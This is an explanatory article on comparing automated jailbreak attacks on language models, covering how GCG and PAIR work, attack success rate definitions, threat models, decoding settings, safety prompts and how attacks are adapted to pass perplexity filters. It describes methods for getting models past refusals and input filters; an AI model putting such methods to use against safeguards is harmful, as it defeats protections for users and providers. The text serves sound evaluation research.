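# Comparing Adversarial Attacks Fairly When Each Brings Its Own Targets, Prompts and Decoding Settings

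## What an attack pipeline contains and how its success is counted

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them on websites. Researchers have since built programs that find them automatically. Jailbreaking is one kind of adversarial attack. Others include altering images so that a classifier mislabels them, tampering with training data (data poisoning), and planting instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant will process (prompt injection).

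The usual evidence that a new attack works better than earlier ones is a percentage called the attack success rate. A published attack is usually a pipeline rather than a single trick, with a chain of steps that starts from a request the model would normally refuse and ends with a verdict on the model's reply. Each step involves choices, and two research groups seldom make the same ones.

Some vocabulary first. The victim model is the model under attack. The goal is the behaviour or request, taken from a benchmark, that the attack must get the victim model to carry out. The target is the specific output an attack aims at on the way there, such as an opening phrase, a false answer or a wrong image class. (Many papers call the victim "the target model", which invites confusion.)

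Suppose that the developers of a chat model have trained it to refuse every request for a limerick about a lighthouse. Two well-known attacks would try to get the limerick in very different ways.

### The limerick through GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG leaves the request for a limerick exactly as the user wrote it and appends a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is the only part it may change.

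The next step is target construction. Zou and colleagues aimed at the start of the reply, here "Sure, here is a limerick about a lighthouse", rather than a complete limerick. They chose this because they thought many different answers would satisfy the request, and a full answer written for one request wouldn't help find a suffix that works for many. The intuition is that a model that starts by agreeing will probably go on to fulfil the request. The target repeats the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone likely by changing the subject altogether.

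The search then has a number to push down. Write $x$ for the whole prompt, suffix included, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the target. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),$$

and the lower it is, the likelier the victim model is to open with the chosen phrase. At each step the program uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss at each position of the suffix, and it shortlists the 256 most promising for each. It draws 512 single-token replacements from these shortlists at random, runs the model to compute the true loss for each, and keeps the best. Because it needs gradients, it needs the model's weights. No second language model takes part.

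The search runs for a fixed 500 steps, which comes to about 256,000 candidate prompts for one limerick. It continues even if a suffix already works at step 40, and the suffix reached at the last step is the one tested.

Decoding settings, such as temperature and maximum length, control how the victim model's reply is sampled. These settings can vary even within one paper, as can the way the final response is selected. When Zou and colleagues sent suffixes developed on open models to commercial ones, they set the temperature to zero for ChatGPT and Claude to get the same reply every time. For Google's PaLM-2, they kept the default settings, which produced more harmful replies. They also checked eight PaLM-2 replies per goal and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

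### The limerick through PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. PAIR needs no gradients and uses a second language model, the attacker model, to write and revise the prompts. In the paper's July 2024 revision, the attacker model is mainly Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model.

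The attacker model receives the goal and instructions to use role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority. It writes a full prompt, which might set the limerick inside a scene from a play. The victim model replies at temperature zero in up to 150 tokens, without earlier attempts in its context. A judge then labels the exchange a success or a failure. After a failure, the prompt, reply and label are added to the attacker model's conversation history, and it writes a revised prompt and assesses whether the revision is an improvement.

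Thirty such conversations run in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so the attack makes at most 90 target calls. A target call is one response generated by the victim model during an attack. The search stops at the first success and returns the prompt that produced it.

This attack differs from GCG in almost every part. It uses the judge's verdict to guide its search, where GCG uses the probability of a phrase. It can revise the entire wording of the request. Two sets of decoding settings need to be reported, because the attacker model samples at temperature 1 for variety while the victim model runs at temperature 0. Both the stopping rule and the choice of the final response depend on success.

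PAIR's success rate also depends on which helper model it uses as the attacker. When Chao and colleagues used PAIR against Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, it succeeded on 88% of goals with Mixtral as the attacker model, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5.

### From replies to a rate

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals for which an attack is judged to have succeeded. The name suggests a share of attempts, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call it misleading for that reason. In the simplest case, the attack yields one final response $r_i$ for each of $n$ goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

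$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, g_i).$$

PAIR's success rate on Vicuna depends heavily on whether it is counted by goals or by attempts. PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 goals, or 88%. Successful runs took 10 target calls on average, and each of the 12 failures presumably used all 90, for a total of about 1,960 calls. Counted by attempts, the success rate would be roughly 4.5%.

Published definitions do not all agree on this point. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, defines ASR for each goal as the share of test cases (finished prompts) that elicit the behaviour. With one prompt per goal, averaging this share over goals gives the same figure as the formula above. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides successful queries by total queries. But for one of its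 17 attacks, which alters only the decoding settings, it generates 50 responses per goal and counts a success if any one passes, which makes success easier to reach.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. It should apply a criterion, which takes some thought to set even when the request is for a limerick. Under Mazeika and colleagues' rules, a clumsy limerick would count because the model clearly tried, but an essay on the history of limericks would not. Judges include human readers, substring matching (mostly for stock refusal phrases) and large models prompted to give a verdict. They make mistakes, and their error rates may differ between attacks. They are also used at different points in the pipeline. When GCG attacks a single goal, a judge is used only after the search ends. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, an open safety classifier,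 both to determine when PAIR stopped and to compute the success rate they published.

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, what they can change and what resources they can use. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish parameter access (white-box), query access (black-box) and no access, in which case the attacker develops prompts on other models and hopes they transfer. GCG in its basic form needs parameter access, while PAIR needs only query access. Research on image classifiers has typically limited how much the attacker can change the input, whereas jailbreak research generally allows any text. Resource use is harder to put on one scale. Chao and colleagues report that a successful PAIR run against Vicuna takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents, while GCG takes 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU. Papers also differ in what they mean by a "step". Chu and colleagues point out that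 a step is a round of optimisation in GCG but a query to the victim model in TAP, a tree-structured relative of PAIR. Chouldechova and colleagues use "threat model" more broadly, to include the success criterion and the distribution of goals.

### Why two published rates can disagree

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR and GCG on version 1.5 of Vicuna-13B and found success rates of 88% for PAIR and 56% for GCG. Mazeika and colleagues ran both attacks on the same model and found the opposite order, with GCG at 67% and PAIR at 47.5%. Their goals included requests for copyrighted text, on which nearly every attack did badly, but GCG also led on the 200 ordinary goals, by 87% to 59%.

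GCG's record against another open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, is more scattered still.

| Source | Goals | Suffix | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | One per goal | Substring matching | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues | 100 others from AdvBench | One for all, developed on 25 separate goals | Substring matching | 84% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 400 text goals from HarmBench | One per goal | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B; text matching for copyright | 32.5% |
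| Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | One per goal | Llama Guard | 2% |

Read alone, the last row makes GCG look nearly useless against this model, while the second makes the model look nearly defenceless. The four rates don't show which difference in setup caused the gap. The goals changed from row to row, and so did either the judge or the way the suffix was made. Reply length also differed, with Chao and colleagues generating 150 tokens and Mazeika and colleagues 512. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the reply length alone could shift ASR by up to 30% under substring matching.

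A gap between two published success rates may come from any part of the pipeline (target, wording, attacker model, search, decoding settings, stopping rule or choice of final response) or from the setting in which it ran, including the version of the victim model, the goals and the judge. Only some of these factors relate to how good the attack is.

In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues tabulated ten earlier papers on automated attacks and human-written jailbreaks and counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups. One used 40 goals and human judgement, another used 390 goals and a judge built on the model ChatGLM, and a third used 42 goals and a GPT-4 judge that saw the prompt and the reply but no description of the goal. GCG's own setup used AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues had built for it. AdvBench contains 500 requests, but Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct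 behaviours among them after merging near-duplicates. Setups also changed between versions of the same paper. The table lists PAIR as tested on 50 AdvBench goals with GPT-4 as judge, as in the 2023 version of the paper, but by July 2024 Chao and colleagues had moved their main experiments to 100 JailbreakBench goals with Llama Guard as judge.

A common attack tested across papers might have made some of these comparisons possible. GCG came closest, as six of the ten papers tested it. The other four tested no attack that appears in any other paper on the list, so their rates cannot be linked to the rest even indirectly. HarmBench was meant to fix this by giving everyone the same goals and judge, but it did not settle how people report their results. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature for their 2026 paper and found that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that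 released code often left out the calculation.

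## Where the environment ends and the attack begins

Two attacks that share HarmBench's goals and judge can still differ in the victim model's temperature, system prompt, maximum reply length and many other settings. Some of these settings should be the same for every attack in a comparison, but others are part of an attack's design, and making them uniform would change the attack.

Evaluators can use the threat model to separate the environment from the attack. The environment includes the goals, the scoring and everything the attacker cannot change, and evaluators should keep it the same for all attacks. Anything else the attacker can change is part of the attack and may differ from one attack to another.

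Chouldechova and colleagues supply notation that helps here. They write a model's response as $L(P;\phi)$, where $P$ is the prompt and $\phi$ is the configuration (system prompt, temperature, maximum number of tokens and so on). Some jailbreaks alter $P$, and others alter $\phi$. Now split $\phi$ into a part $e$ that the attacker cannot touch and a part $a$ that they can. An attack is then a procedure for choosing $P$ and $a$, and its success rate is always a rate at some particular $e$:

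$$\text{ASR}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i;\, e, a_i),\, g_i\big).$$

A comparison of two attacks is fair when $e$, the goals $g_i$ and the judge $J$ are the same for both. The comparison then measures the effect of differences in $P_i$ and $a_i$.

Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it, can be an attack in one evaluation and ruled out by the environment in another. Some developer interfaces have allowed it, but chat applications generally don't. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran prefilling as one of ten attacks. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ruled it out because their attacker can only send one message through a chat interface. Both choices are defensible, but a success rate for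 prefilling is meaningful only if the evaluation assumes the attacker can prefill.

Under this rule, authors can still choose the threat model that makes their attack look best. But the rule turns any dispute over that choice into a factual one about what a person attacking this sort of system can do.

That question is harder to answer for open models, which most of these experiments use. Anyone who downloads a model's weights controls everything, and could retrain the model until it stopped refusing, so they would hardly need a jailbreak. An experiment on a downloaded model therefore makes most sense as a stand-in for one on a model that a company serves to the public, and $e$ should be whatever that company would use.

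### Who controls each setting

The table gives the usual position for six settings. An API is the interface a developer's program uses to send requests to a model. Providers differ, so anyone designing a comparison should check the service being used.

| Setting | Chat application | API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Provider | Attacker | Attacker |
| System prompt | Provider | Whoever wrote the program, possibly the attacker | Attacker |
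| Chat template | Provider | Provider | Attacker |
| Quantization | Provider | Provider | Attacker |
| Input filter | Provider | Provider | Attacker |
| Maximum reply length | Provider | Attacker, up to the provider's limit | Attacker |

Temperature is the clearest example of a setting that can belong to either the environment or the attack. In a chat application it belongs to the environment, so a comparison should hold it at the provider's value, or a plausible guess at it, for every attack. An attack that works only by changing decoding settings, like one of the 17 that Chu and colleagues tested, should then be excluded, since no user of the application could carry it out. The same attack is legitimate through an API that exposes the setting. There, fixing the temperature at zero for every attack would in effect disqualify this one and might weaken others, especially those that draw many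 samples.

**The system prompt** is text that a provider or developer places ahead of the user's message. Many system prompts include reminders to be safe. *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) lists whether nine earlier jailbreak methods were tested with such reminders. Three methods, including GCG, were always tested with them, and five were tested with them only some of the time. AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, was never tested with them. The published success rates for GCG and AutoDAN therefore came from different environments, even if the goals and judge were the same.

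Xu and colleagues then built a benchmark, JailTrickBench, to measure how much such details matter. They varied four factors for the victim (model size, fine-tuning, safety prompt and chat template) and four for the attacker (the attacker model's ability, suffix length, search budget and the type of harm requested). The table below shows attack success rates, in percent, for two of the victim's settings on 50 AdvBench goals. The chat template is the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The "generic" template, which Xu and colleagues call zero-shot, replaces the model's usual one.

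| Victim model | AutoDAN, safety prompt absent → present | PAIR, absent → present | AutoDAN, own template → generic | PAIR, own → generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 28 → 46 | 16 → 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 14 → 68 | 8 → 26 |
| Vicuna 7B | 90 → 64 | 68 → 32 | 90 → 80 | 68 → 80 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 88 → 60 | 42 → 26 | 84 → 82 | 44 → 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 90 → 82 | 88 → 60 | 86 → 74 | 86 → 80 |

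The safety prompt lowered the success rate in all ten pairings, and it also changed how the attacks compare. On Mistral, AutoDAN and PAIR are nearly equal without the prompt, at 90% and 88%, but AutoDAN leads by 22 points with it. Giving both attacks the same system prompt is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because the choice of prompt affects which attack comes out ahead and by how much.

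Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's own template makes it more robust, but in five of the ten pairings the attack did better against the model's own template. With 50 goals, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so several of the differences could be chance, though the jump from 14% to 68% for AutoDAN on Llama 3 is too large to be. The template can also remove the gap between two attacks. On Vicuna, AutoDAN leads PAIR by 22 points under the model's own template but ties with it under the generic one. An attacker using a hosted model normally can't change the template, so a comparison should use exactly the one the model's developer specifies.

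Beyer and colleagues ran a similar check with GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 HarmBench goals, counting a goal as achieved if the prompt worked at any step of the search. In their reference run, which used the template recommended by Meta, the model's developer, GCG succeeded on 77% of goals. With the default template from Hugging Face, a widely used software library, it succeeded on 85%. When they left out the system message, the rate fell to 47%.

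That last result conflicts with the JailTrickBench finding that removing a system prompt helped the attacks. The two experiments used different victim models, attacks and system prompts. Xu and colleagues added a prompt written to discourage harmful answers, while Beyer and colleagues removed the one that the developer's instructions call for. A reader who knows only that one paper used a system prompt and another did not can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down, so the attacks have to be run with the same system prompt from the start.

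**Quantization** means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Users of a hosted model don't choose it, but researchers do when a model won't fit on their hardware, and they may not mention it. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, quantizing a model to 8-bit integers lowered the success rate from 77% to 71% with the template held fixed, a difference of six goals, which could easily be noise. They report a drop of 14 points, but that compares the quantized run with one that used the Hugging Face template, so it also includes the effect of changing the template. Keeping the precision fixed takes no extra work and removes the doubt, but the evidence that it matters is weak.

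A less visible setting determines which inputs count as possible. GCG edits tokens, whereas a person using a chat application types characters, and some token sequences can't be produced by typing. They may include the control tokens that mark the end of a message, or break words where the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) never would. An attack that relies on such a sequence works only in the laboratory. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used code, including HarmBench's, often lets some of these sequences through, and they advise ensuring that every candidate is a string a user could submit. In their test, the stricter filter made little difference (77% against 78%). All attacks that edit tokens should still face the same filter, because it enforces the threat model.

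JailTrickBench shows how much an attacker's choice of settings can change an attack's success rate. GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 2% with its usual 20-token suffix and 60% with 70 tokens. Replacing Vicuna-13B with GPT-4 as the attacker model raised the success rate of prompt-writing attacks from 8% to 30%. Where the threat model doesn't limit prompt length or helper models, these settings belong to the attack. A comparison has to treat the type of harm as part of the environment, although JailTrickBench places it on the attacker's side and real attackers do choose what to ask for. Requests involving economic harm succeeded more often than requests for private information, so an attack tested only on economic harm would look better than it is.

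The same benchmark shows that an environment can treat attacks equally yet be too tough to reveal which is better. Xu and colleagues combined their settings into weak, normal and strong versions of both attacker and victim. Against the strongest victim (Llama 2 13B with a safety prompt and its own template), PAIR scored zero both with a weak attacker model and 20 queries and with GPT-4 and 100 queries. Against the normal victim, Vicuna-13B with a safety prompt, the same two versions scored 16% and 80%.

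### HarmBench's pipeline and the length of a reply

HarmBench's three-step pipeline comes close to building the division between environment and attack into software. First, an attack turns the goals into finished prompts. Next, the victim model answers each prompt with greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token, and generates 512 tokens. Finally, a classifier marks each reply as a success or a failure.

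The first step is part of the attack, and the other two are part of the environment. During its search, an attack may call the victim model under its own settings, as PAIR does when it limits replies to 150 tokens, but it passes on only the finished prompt. This boundary is clear, but it excludes any attack that isn't a prompt, such as one that works through temperature or prefilling. HarmBench's pipeline therefore suits threat models in which the attacker controls only the text.

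Mazeika and colleagues adopted greedy decoding for efficiency, because it requires only one reply per prompt. Beyer and colleagues object that real chat services sample their replies. A model that refuses in its greedy reply may comply in a fair share of sampled ones, so greedy decoding can make it look safer than it is. Under the rule, they are right about chat applications, where the environment ought to be the provider's sampling settings. Greedy decoding can also hide differences between attacks. A prompt that produces the limerick in 55% of sampled replies and one that produces it in 95% may both pass a single greedy test. Beyer and colleagues still used greedy decoding in their own experiments, and it remains the usual choice.

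Reply length has caused more argument. HarmBench holds it constant because Mazeika and colleagues found that it could change success rates by up to 30% under substring matching, with longer replies giving lower rates.

The more a model writes, the more likely it is to use a phrase that the evaluation counts as a refusal. The list of refusal phrases that Xu and colleagues compiled from earlier papers includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "illegal", "never" and "awesome coffee". Suppose the model agrees to write the lighthouse limerick and its last line contains the word "never". The attack counts as a success if the evaluation cuts the reply off after two lines, but as a failure if the model finishes the poem.

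Mazeika and colleagues treated reply length as a setting that papers had neglected to standardise. They trained a classifier that depends less on length and chose 512 tokens so that its verdicts would stabilise. Chouldechova and colleagues think that calling length a confounding factor misdescribes the problem. They argue that adding words to the end of a reply shouldn't turn a success into a failure, unless a later disclaimer can make harmful text harmless. If the measured success rate falls as replies get longer, the likely cause is a judge whose error rate depends on length. In the body of their paper they call this explanation plausible, and they support it with an argument rather than a measurement.

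The direction of the effect is strong evidence for their view. Length can change the true outcome, because a short limit may cut off a reply before it reaches anything harmful, and some models refuse at first and comply later. In both cases a longer reply reveals more successes, so with a perfect judge the success rate should stay level or rise as the limit goes up. Mazeika and colleagues saw it fall, so the drop must come mostly from the judge. Fixing the length keeps the judge's error from varying with the limit but doesn't remove the error.

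The length of the scored reply is part of the scoring, so it belongs to the environment even when an API lets the attacker set a limit. If attacks could choose how much of the reply the judge sees, an attack could raise its score under substring matching by requesting short replies, without eliciting anything more from the victim model. Each attack can still set the length of the replies it uses during its search.

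Beyer and colleagues note that some papers fix the number of tokens the victim generates, while others fix the number the judge receives. They see arguments for both but prefer scoring the whole reply, up to the point where the model ends its turn, because that is what a user of a chat service would receive. This fits the rule better than a 512-token limit does. The two policies agree when the model finishes within 512 tokens but can give different results when it doesn't, most obviously when the harmful material comes late. A full reply also gives an inaccurate judge more chances to err, so the policy works best with a judge whose accuracy has been tested at different lengths.

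### One filter for every attack

Many providers run prompts through an input filter before passing them to the model, and the attacker can't switch it off. Every attack in the comparison should face the same filter. Holding this part of the environment fixed can still produce an unfair result, though, because an attack designed without a filter in mind may fail for reasons that a small change would fix.

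Boreiko and colleagues address this by imposing one constraint on all attacks and adapting each attack to it. The constraint is modeled on the shared limit on changes to an image, which made results on image classifiers comparable. Jailbreaks range from strings of gibberish to ordinary persuasion, and their developers had judged them by different combinations of success, fluency, speed and length.

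The constraint is a ceiling on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is. Earlier perplexity filters used a language model to compute it, so the result depended on the model. Boreiko and colleagues used a simple count of adjacent pairs of tokens in a trillion tokens of books, websites, code and other text. If $C$ counts how often a token or a pair occurs, the probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

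$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

with one added to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is the geometric mean of the seven inverse probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

The filter slides a window along the prompt and rejects the prompt if the window's perplexity reaches 38,276. The limit is lenient, chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The calculation uses no language model, so the limit is the same for every model under attack.

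All attacks also share the rest of the environment. The attacker sends a single message and cannot remove the system prompt or change the chat template. The system prompt is the safety prompt written for Llama 2, whichever model is attacked. Boreiko and colleagues allow access to the weights, though only GCG needs it, and report the computation each attack uses.

Boreiko and colleagues then changed each attack as little as its design allowed. The adapted GCG considers only replacement tokens that keep the prompt under the limit. PAIR keeps only the prompts from its attacker model that pass the filter. PRS, a random search that places the request and a suffix inside a fixed template, accepts a change only if it lowers the loss and passes the filter. They tried several adaptations for each attack and reported the best, and they consulted the developers of PRS when their first attempts with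 it proved weak. Most attacks kept their own stopping rules, but they let BEAST, a fast suffix attack that normally stops after a minute, run longer.

The table gives average success rates over ten open models.

| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The original versions of PRS and GCG almost never get past the filter. If Boreiko and colleagues had imposed it without adapting the attacks, those two would have ranked last and AutoDAN presumably first. Readers would have concluded that fluent attacks beat gibberish once a filter is in place. After adaptation, PRS loses only seven points on average and stays far ahead. It falls from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B.

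Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks which search over individual tokens significantly outperform those that use a language model to write prompts. Their figures support this firmly for PRS but less so for GCG. With the filter in place, GCG beats AutoDAN on six of the ten models and trails it on four, with an average lead of five points. PRS also owes some of its strength to its template, which the search doesn't change. The results show that the whole PRS pipeline is the strongest of the five in this environment, but not how much of its strength comes from searching over tokens.

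The environment needs the same scrutiny. If the target system has no perplexity filter, the left-hand column is the relevant one, because the filter would remove PRS and GCG successes that a real attacker would have had. The choice to use the Llama 2 safety prompt also matters. On Vicuna-13B, even without the filter, GCG succeeds on 70% of goals and PAIR on 19%, whereas Chao and colleagues found PAIR well ahead on that model. The two studies also differ in their goals and judge, but JailTrickBench found that a safety prompt cut PAIR's success on the smaller Vicuna by more than half, so the prompt may account for a good part of PAIR's fall. A provider serving Vicuna would have no particular reason to use a prompt written for Llama 2.

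## The case for and against a common template

A paper that compares attacks can support the claim that one attack, as published, succeeds more often than another, or the claim that the idea behind it, such as a new way of searching for prompts, is better than the other's. For example, Boreiko and colleagues' experiment with a shared filter supports the first kind of claim about PRS but not the second.

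A common template gives every attack the same targets, prompt wording and decoding settings, whatever its authors used. Whether that makes a comparison fairer or spoils it depends largely on which claim the comparison is meant to support. In a component comparison, evaluators vary one part, such as the search procedure, and hold the others equal, and a common template is one way to do this. In a whole-pipeline comparison, they run each attack with all its own parts in the same environment.

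### Two claims, two estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the idea of an estimand from statistics, where it means the quantity in the world that a measured rate should estimate. They imagine a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those rates are indisputable as a description of the patients in the trial. But calling the new treatment better is a claim about other patients, and it assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, rather than side effects or cost. Researchers can make the same kind of inference when they judge an attack by its success rate on a few hundred goals.

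For a jailbreak, they define the estimand by a success criterion, a distribution of goals (of which the benchmark's goals are a sample) and the attacker's conditions, including resources and information. Two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two estimands makes sense. For example, it makes no sense to compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, however large the trial. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

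To apply this to the two claims, write an attack as a pair $(m, r)$, where $m$ is the part whose merit is in question and $r$ is everything else its authors supplied. Let $\alpha(m, r)$ be the attack's true probability of success on a goal from the chosen distribution, in a fixed environment. The claim that A as published beats B concerns

$$\Delta_{\text{whole}} = \alpha(m_A, r_A) - \alpha(m_B, r_B),$$

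whereas the claim that A's idea is better concerns

$$\Delta_{\text{comp}}(r) = \alpha(m_A, r) - \alpha(m_B, r)$$

for some shared $r$. A line of algebra connects them:

$$\Delta_{\text{whole}} = \Delta_{\text{comp}}(r_A) + \big[\alpha(m_B, r_A) - \alpha(m_B, r_B)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what B would gain by using the rest of A's pipeline. Suppose A succeeds on 60% of goals and B on 50%, but B would reach 65% with A's opening phrase and attacker model. As published, A is better by 10 points, but its search procedure is 5 points worse than B's. Offering the 10-point lead as evidence for A's search procedure is a failure of coherence, because the lead measures a different estimand, the difference between the two attacks as published. Testing more goals won't fix this.

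A common template does nothing to make measurements valid, and Chouldechova and colleagues are surely right that "standardization of the experimental setup is not enough". They examined the ten "Political Activities" requests that Chu and colleagues had used as goals, and found that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Every attack faced the same ten requests, but a high success rate on them is still little evidence of harm. A common template also does not correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one attack's replies than on another's.

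### Why impose a template

The argument for a common template begins with the fact that published attacks differ in many parts at once, and almost any of these can change the success rate. In JailTrickBench, changing the suffix length alone changed GCG's success rate. So if a new paper combines a new search procedure with a longer suffix and a better attacker model, its higher success rate could come from any of the three. The suffix length and the attacker model are confounders, because they affect the success rate and vary along with the search procedure being studied.

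If evaluators give two attacks the same suffix length, attacker model and target phrase, none of these can explain why one does better, so the difference must come from the search procedure.

A common template also has practical benefits. Researchers who know which search procedure and which wording work best can try combining them. A common template also keeps readers from mistaking the effect of looser rules for a better attack.

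The attacker model and the suffix length are confounders only if the question is about the search method. If the question is which published attack succeeds more often, they are part of the attacks being compared, and equalising them removes some of what makes one attack better than the other.

Sharing a part also doesn't necessarily remove its influence, because the same part can matter much more to one attack than to another. A badly chosen target phrase could ruin GCG's search but would make much less difference to PAIR's, which follows a judge's verdict. When evaluators impose a phrase $r$ on both, the remaining gap is $\Delta_{\text{comp}}(r)$. The argument establishes that this gap comes from the search given $r$, but not that another phrase would produce the same gap, or even one in the same direction.

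### Why leave pipelines alone

People who build attacks tune the parts to work together, so when evaluators replace one part, the settings of the others may no longer be suitable. For example, GCG's target repeats the user's request to keep the search from settling on suffixes that change the subject. A different search might not need that precaution, and GCG without it might fail for reasons unrelated to its gradients.

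Evaluators would also probably take a common template from a well-known attack, which could favor that attack. Suppose they give every suffix attack GCG's 20 tokens, style of opening phrase and 500 steps. GCG then runs under settings its developers chose, while its rivals run under settings their developers may have rejected. If GCG wins, nobody can tell how much of its lead comes from the template.

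Finally, the attacks in such an experiment are hybrids that nobody proposed, and an attacker who could download the original would have no reason to use them. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often the original attacks work.

Defenders of templates can answer each of these points, with varying success. They can retune each attack to the template, as Boreiko and colleagues did for their filter. That deals with the mismatch between parts, but it takes a lot of labour, and the evaluators' skill becomes another thing that might differ between attacks. To avoid favouring one attack, defenders can use several templates, including each attack's own, which leads to crossed experiments where each method runs with every other method's parts. They can defend hybrids by saying that any experiment that isolates one part has to build something artificial. That is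 a good answer if the claim is about the part, but it doesn't answer the company's question.

If a paper presents an idea as a general improvement, but the idea stops working outside its original pipeline, a common template exposes the overclaim. Opponents of the template can fairly respond that failure under one template shows only that the idea is not general. It might still be the best available when used with its original components.

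A common template therefore supports claims about a component at the template tested, but the same results can't be used to rank published attacks. The arguments for and against a template conflict only when a paper uses a single template and draws a general conclusion about an idea. If $\Delta_{\text{comp}}(r)$ is large for one $r$ and negative for another, the claim "A's search is better" is incomplete unless it specifies the other parts used with that search.

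### Mixtral in place of closed models

Some of the attacks in HarmBench originally called a closed commercial model during their search, either to write prompts or to judge attempts. PAIR and TAP, for example, used GPT-4 as the judge that guides the search. Mazeika and colleagues replaced these closed models with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to keep within a budget.

They give two reasons for replacing closed helper models with open ones. First, it cut the cost of an experiment with 400 text goals and 29 text models. PAIR and TAP may call their helpers many times for each of the 11,600 combinations. Second, it made it possible to compare how much computation the attacks use, which is hard when a company runs the helper and doesn't disclose its size. They chose an open model as the final judge partly because a company can alter a closed model without warning or withdraw it, after which nobody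 can repeat the experiment. That reason applies equally to helpers. They concede that the replacement can make attacks less effective, but don't say by how much.

An open helper model isn't always weaker. Chao and colleagues later found that PAIR succeeded against Vicuna more often with Mixtral as its attacker than with GPT-3.5. But HarmBench's results hint that replacing GPT-4 lowered success rates. Alongside TAP, Mazeika and colleagues tested TAP-Transfer, which runs TAP with Mixtral as the attacker and GPT-4 as both judge and victim, then reuses the finished prompts on other models. When the final victim is also GPT-4, TAP-Transfer is roughly ordinary TAP with a GPT-4 judge. The table shows success rates on HarmBench's 200 ordinary goals.

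| Victim model | TAP | TAP-Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 43.7% | 66.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.5% | 4.0% |

On GPT-4 Turbo the rate nearly doubles. On Vicuna, prompts that TAP had developed against a different model did better than prompts it had developed against Vicuna, the reverse of what one would normally expect from a transfer attack. This is only indirect evidence that the change of judge mattered. Mazeika and colleagues don't say which version of GPT-4 was the variant's victim, and the two runs may have differed in other ways, such as the number of attempts. A harder victim during the search may also have produced stronger prompts. Still, the gap is 40 points, so the change of judge is hard to dismiss as minor.

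The replacement also affected some attacks more than others. GCG uses no helper model, so it was unaffected. On Vicuna-13B it succeeded on 87% of the ordinary goals, 16 points more than TAP but only 8 more than TAP-Transfer, so the size of its lead depends on which of the two it is compared with.

HarmBench's figure for TAP is therefore narrower than most readers would expect. It estimates how often TAP works for someone who will use only an open helper. That is useful, because many attackers are in that position, but it isn't the success rate of TAP as published. The replacement also means that the comparison with GCG is no longer between whole pipelines, yet it doesn't isolate TAP's idea either, because the two attacks still differ in nearly everything else. Rerunning TAP with its original judge on a few dozen goals would have shown how much the cheaper replacement changed its success rate.

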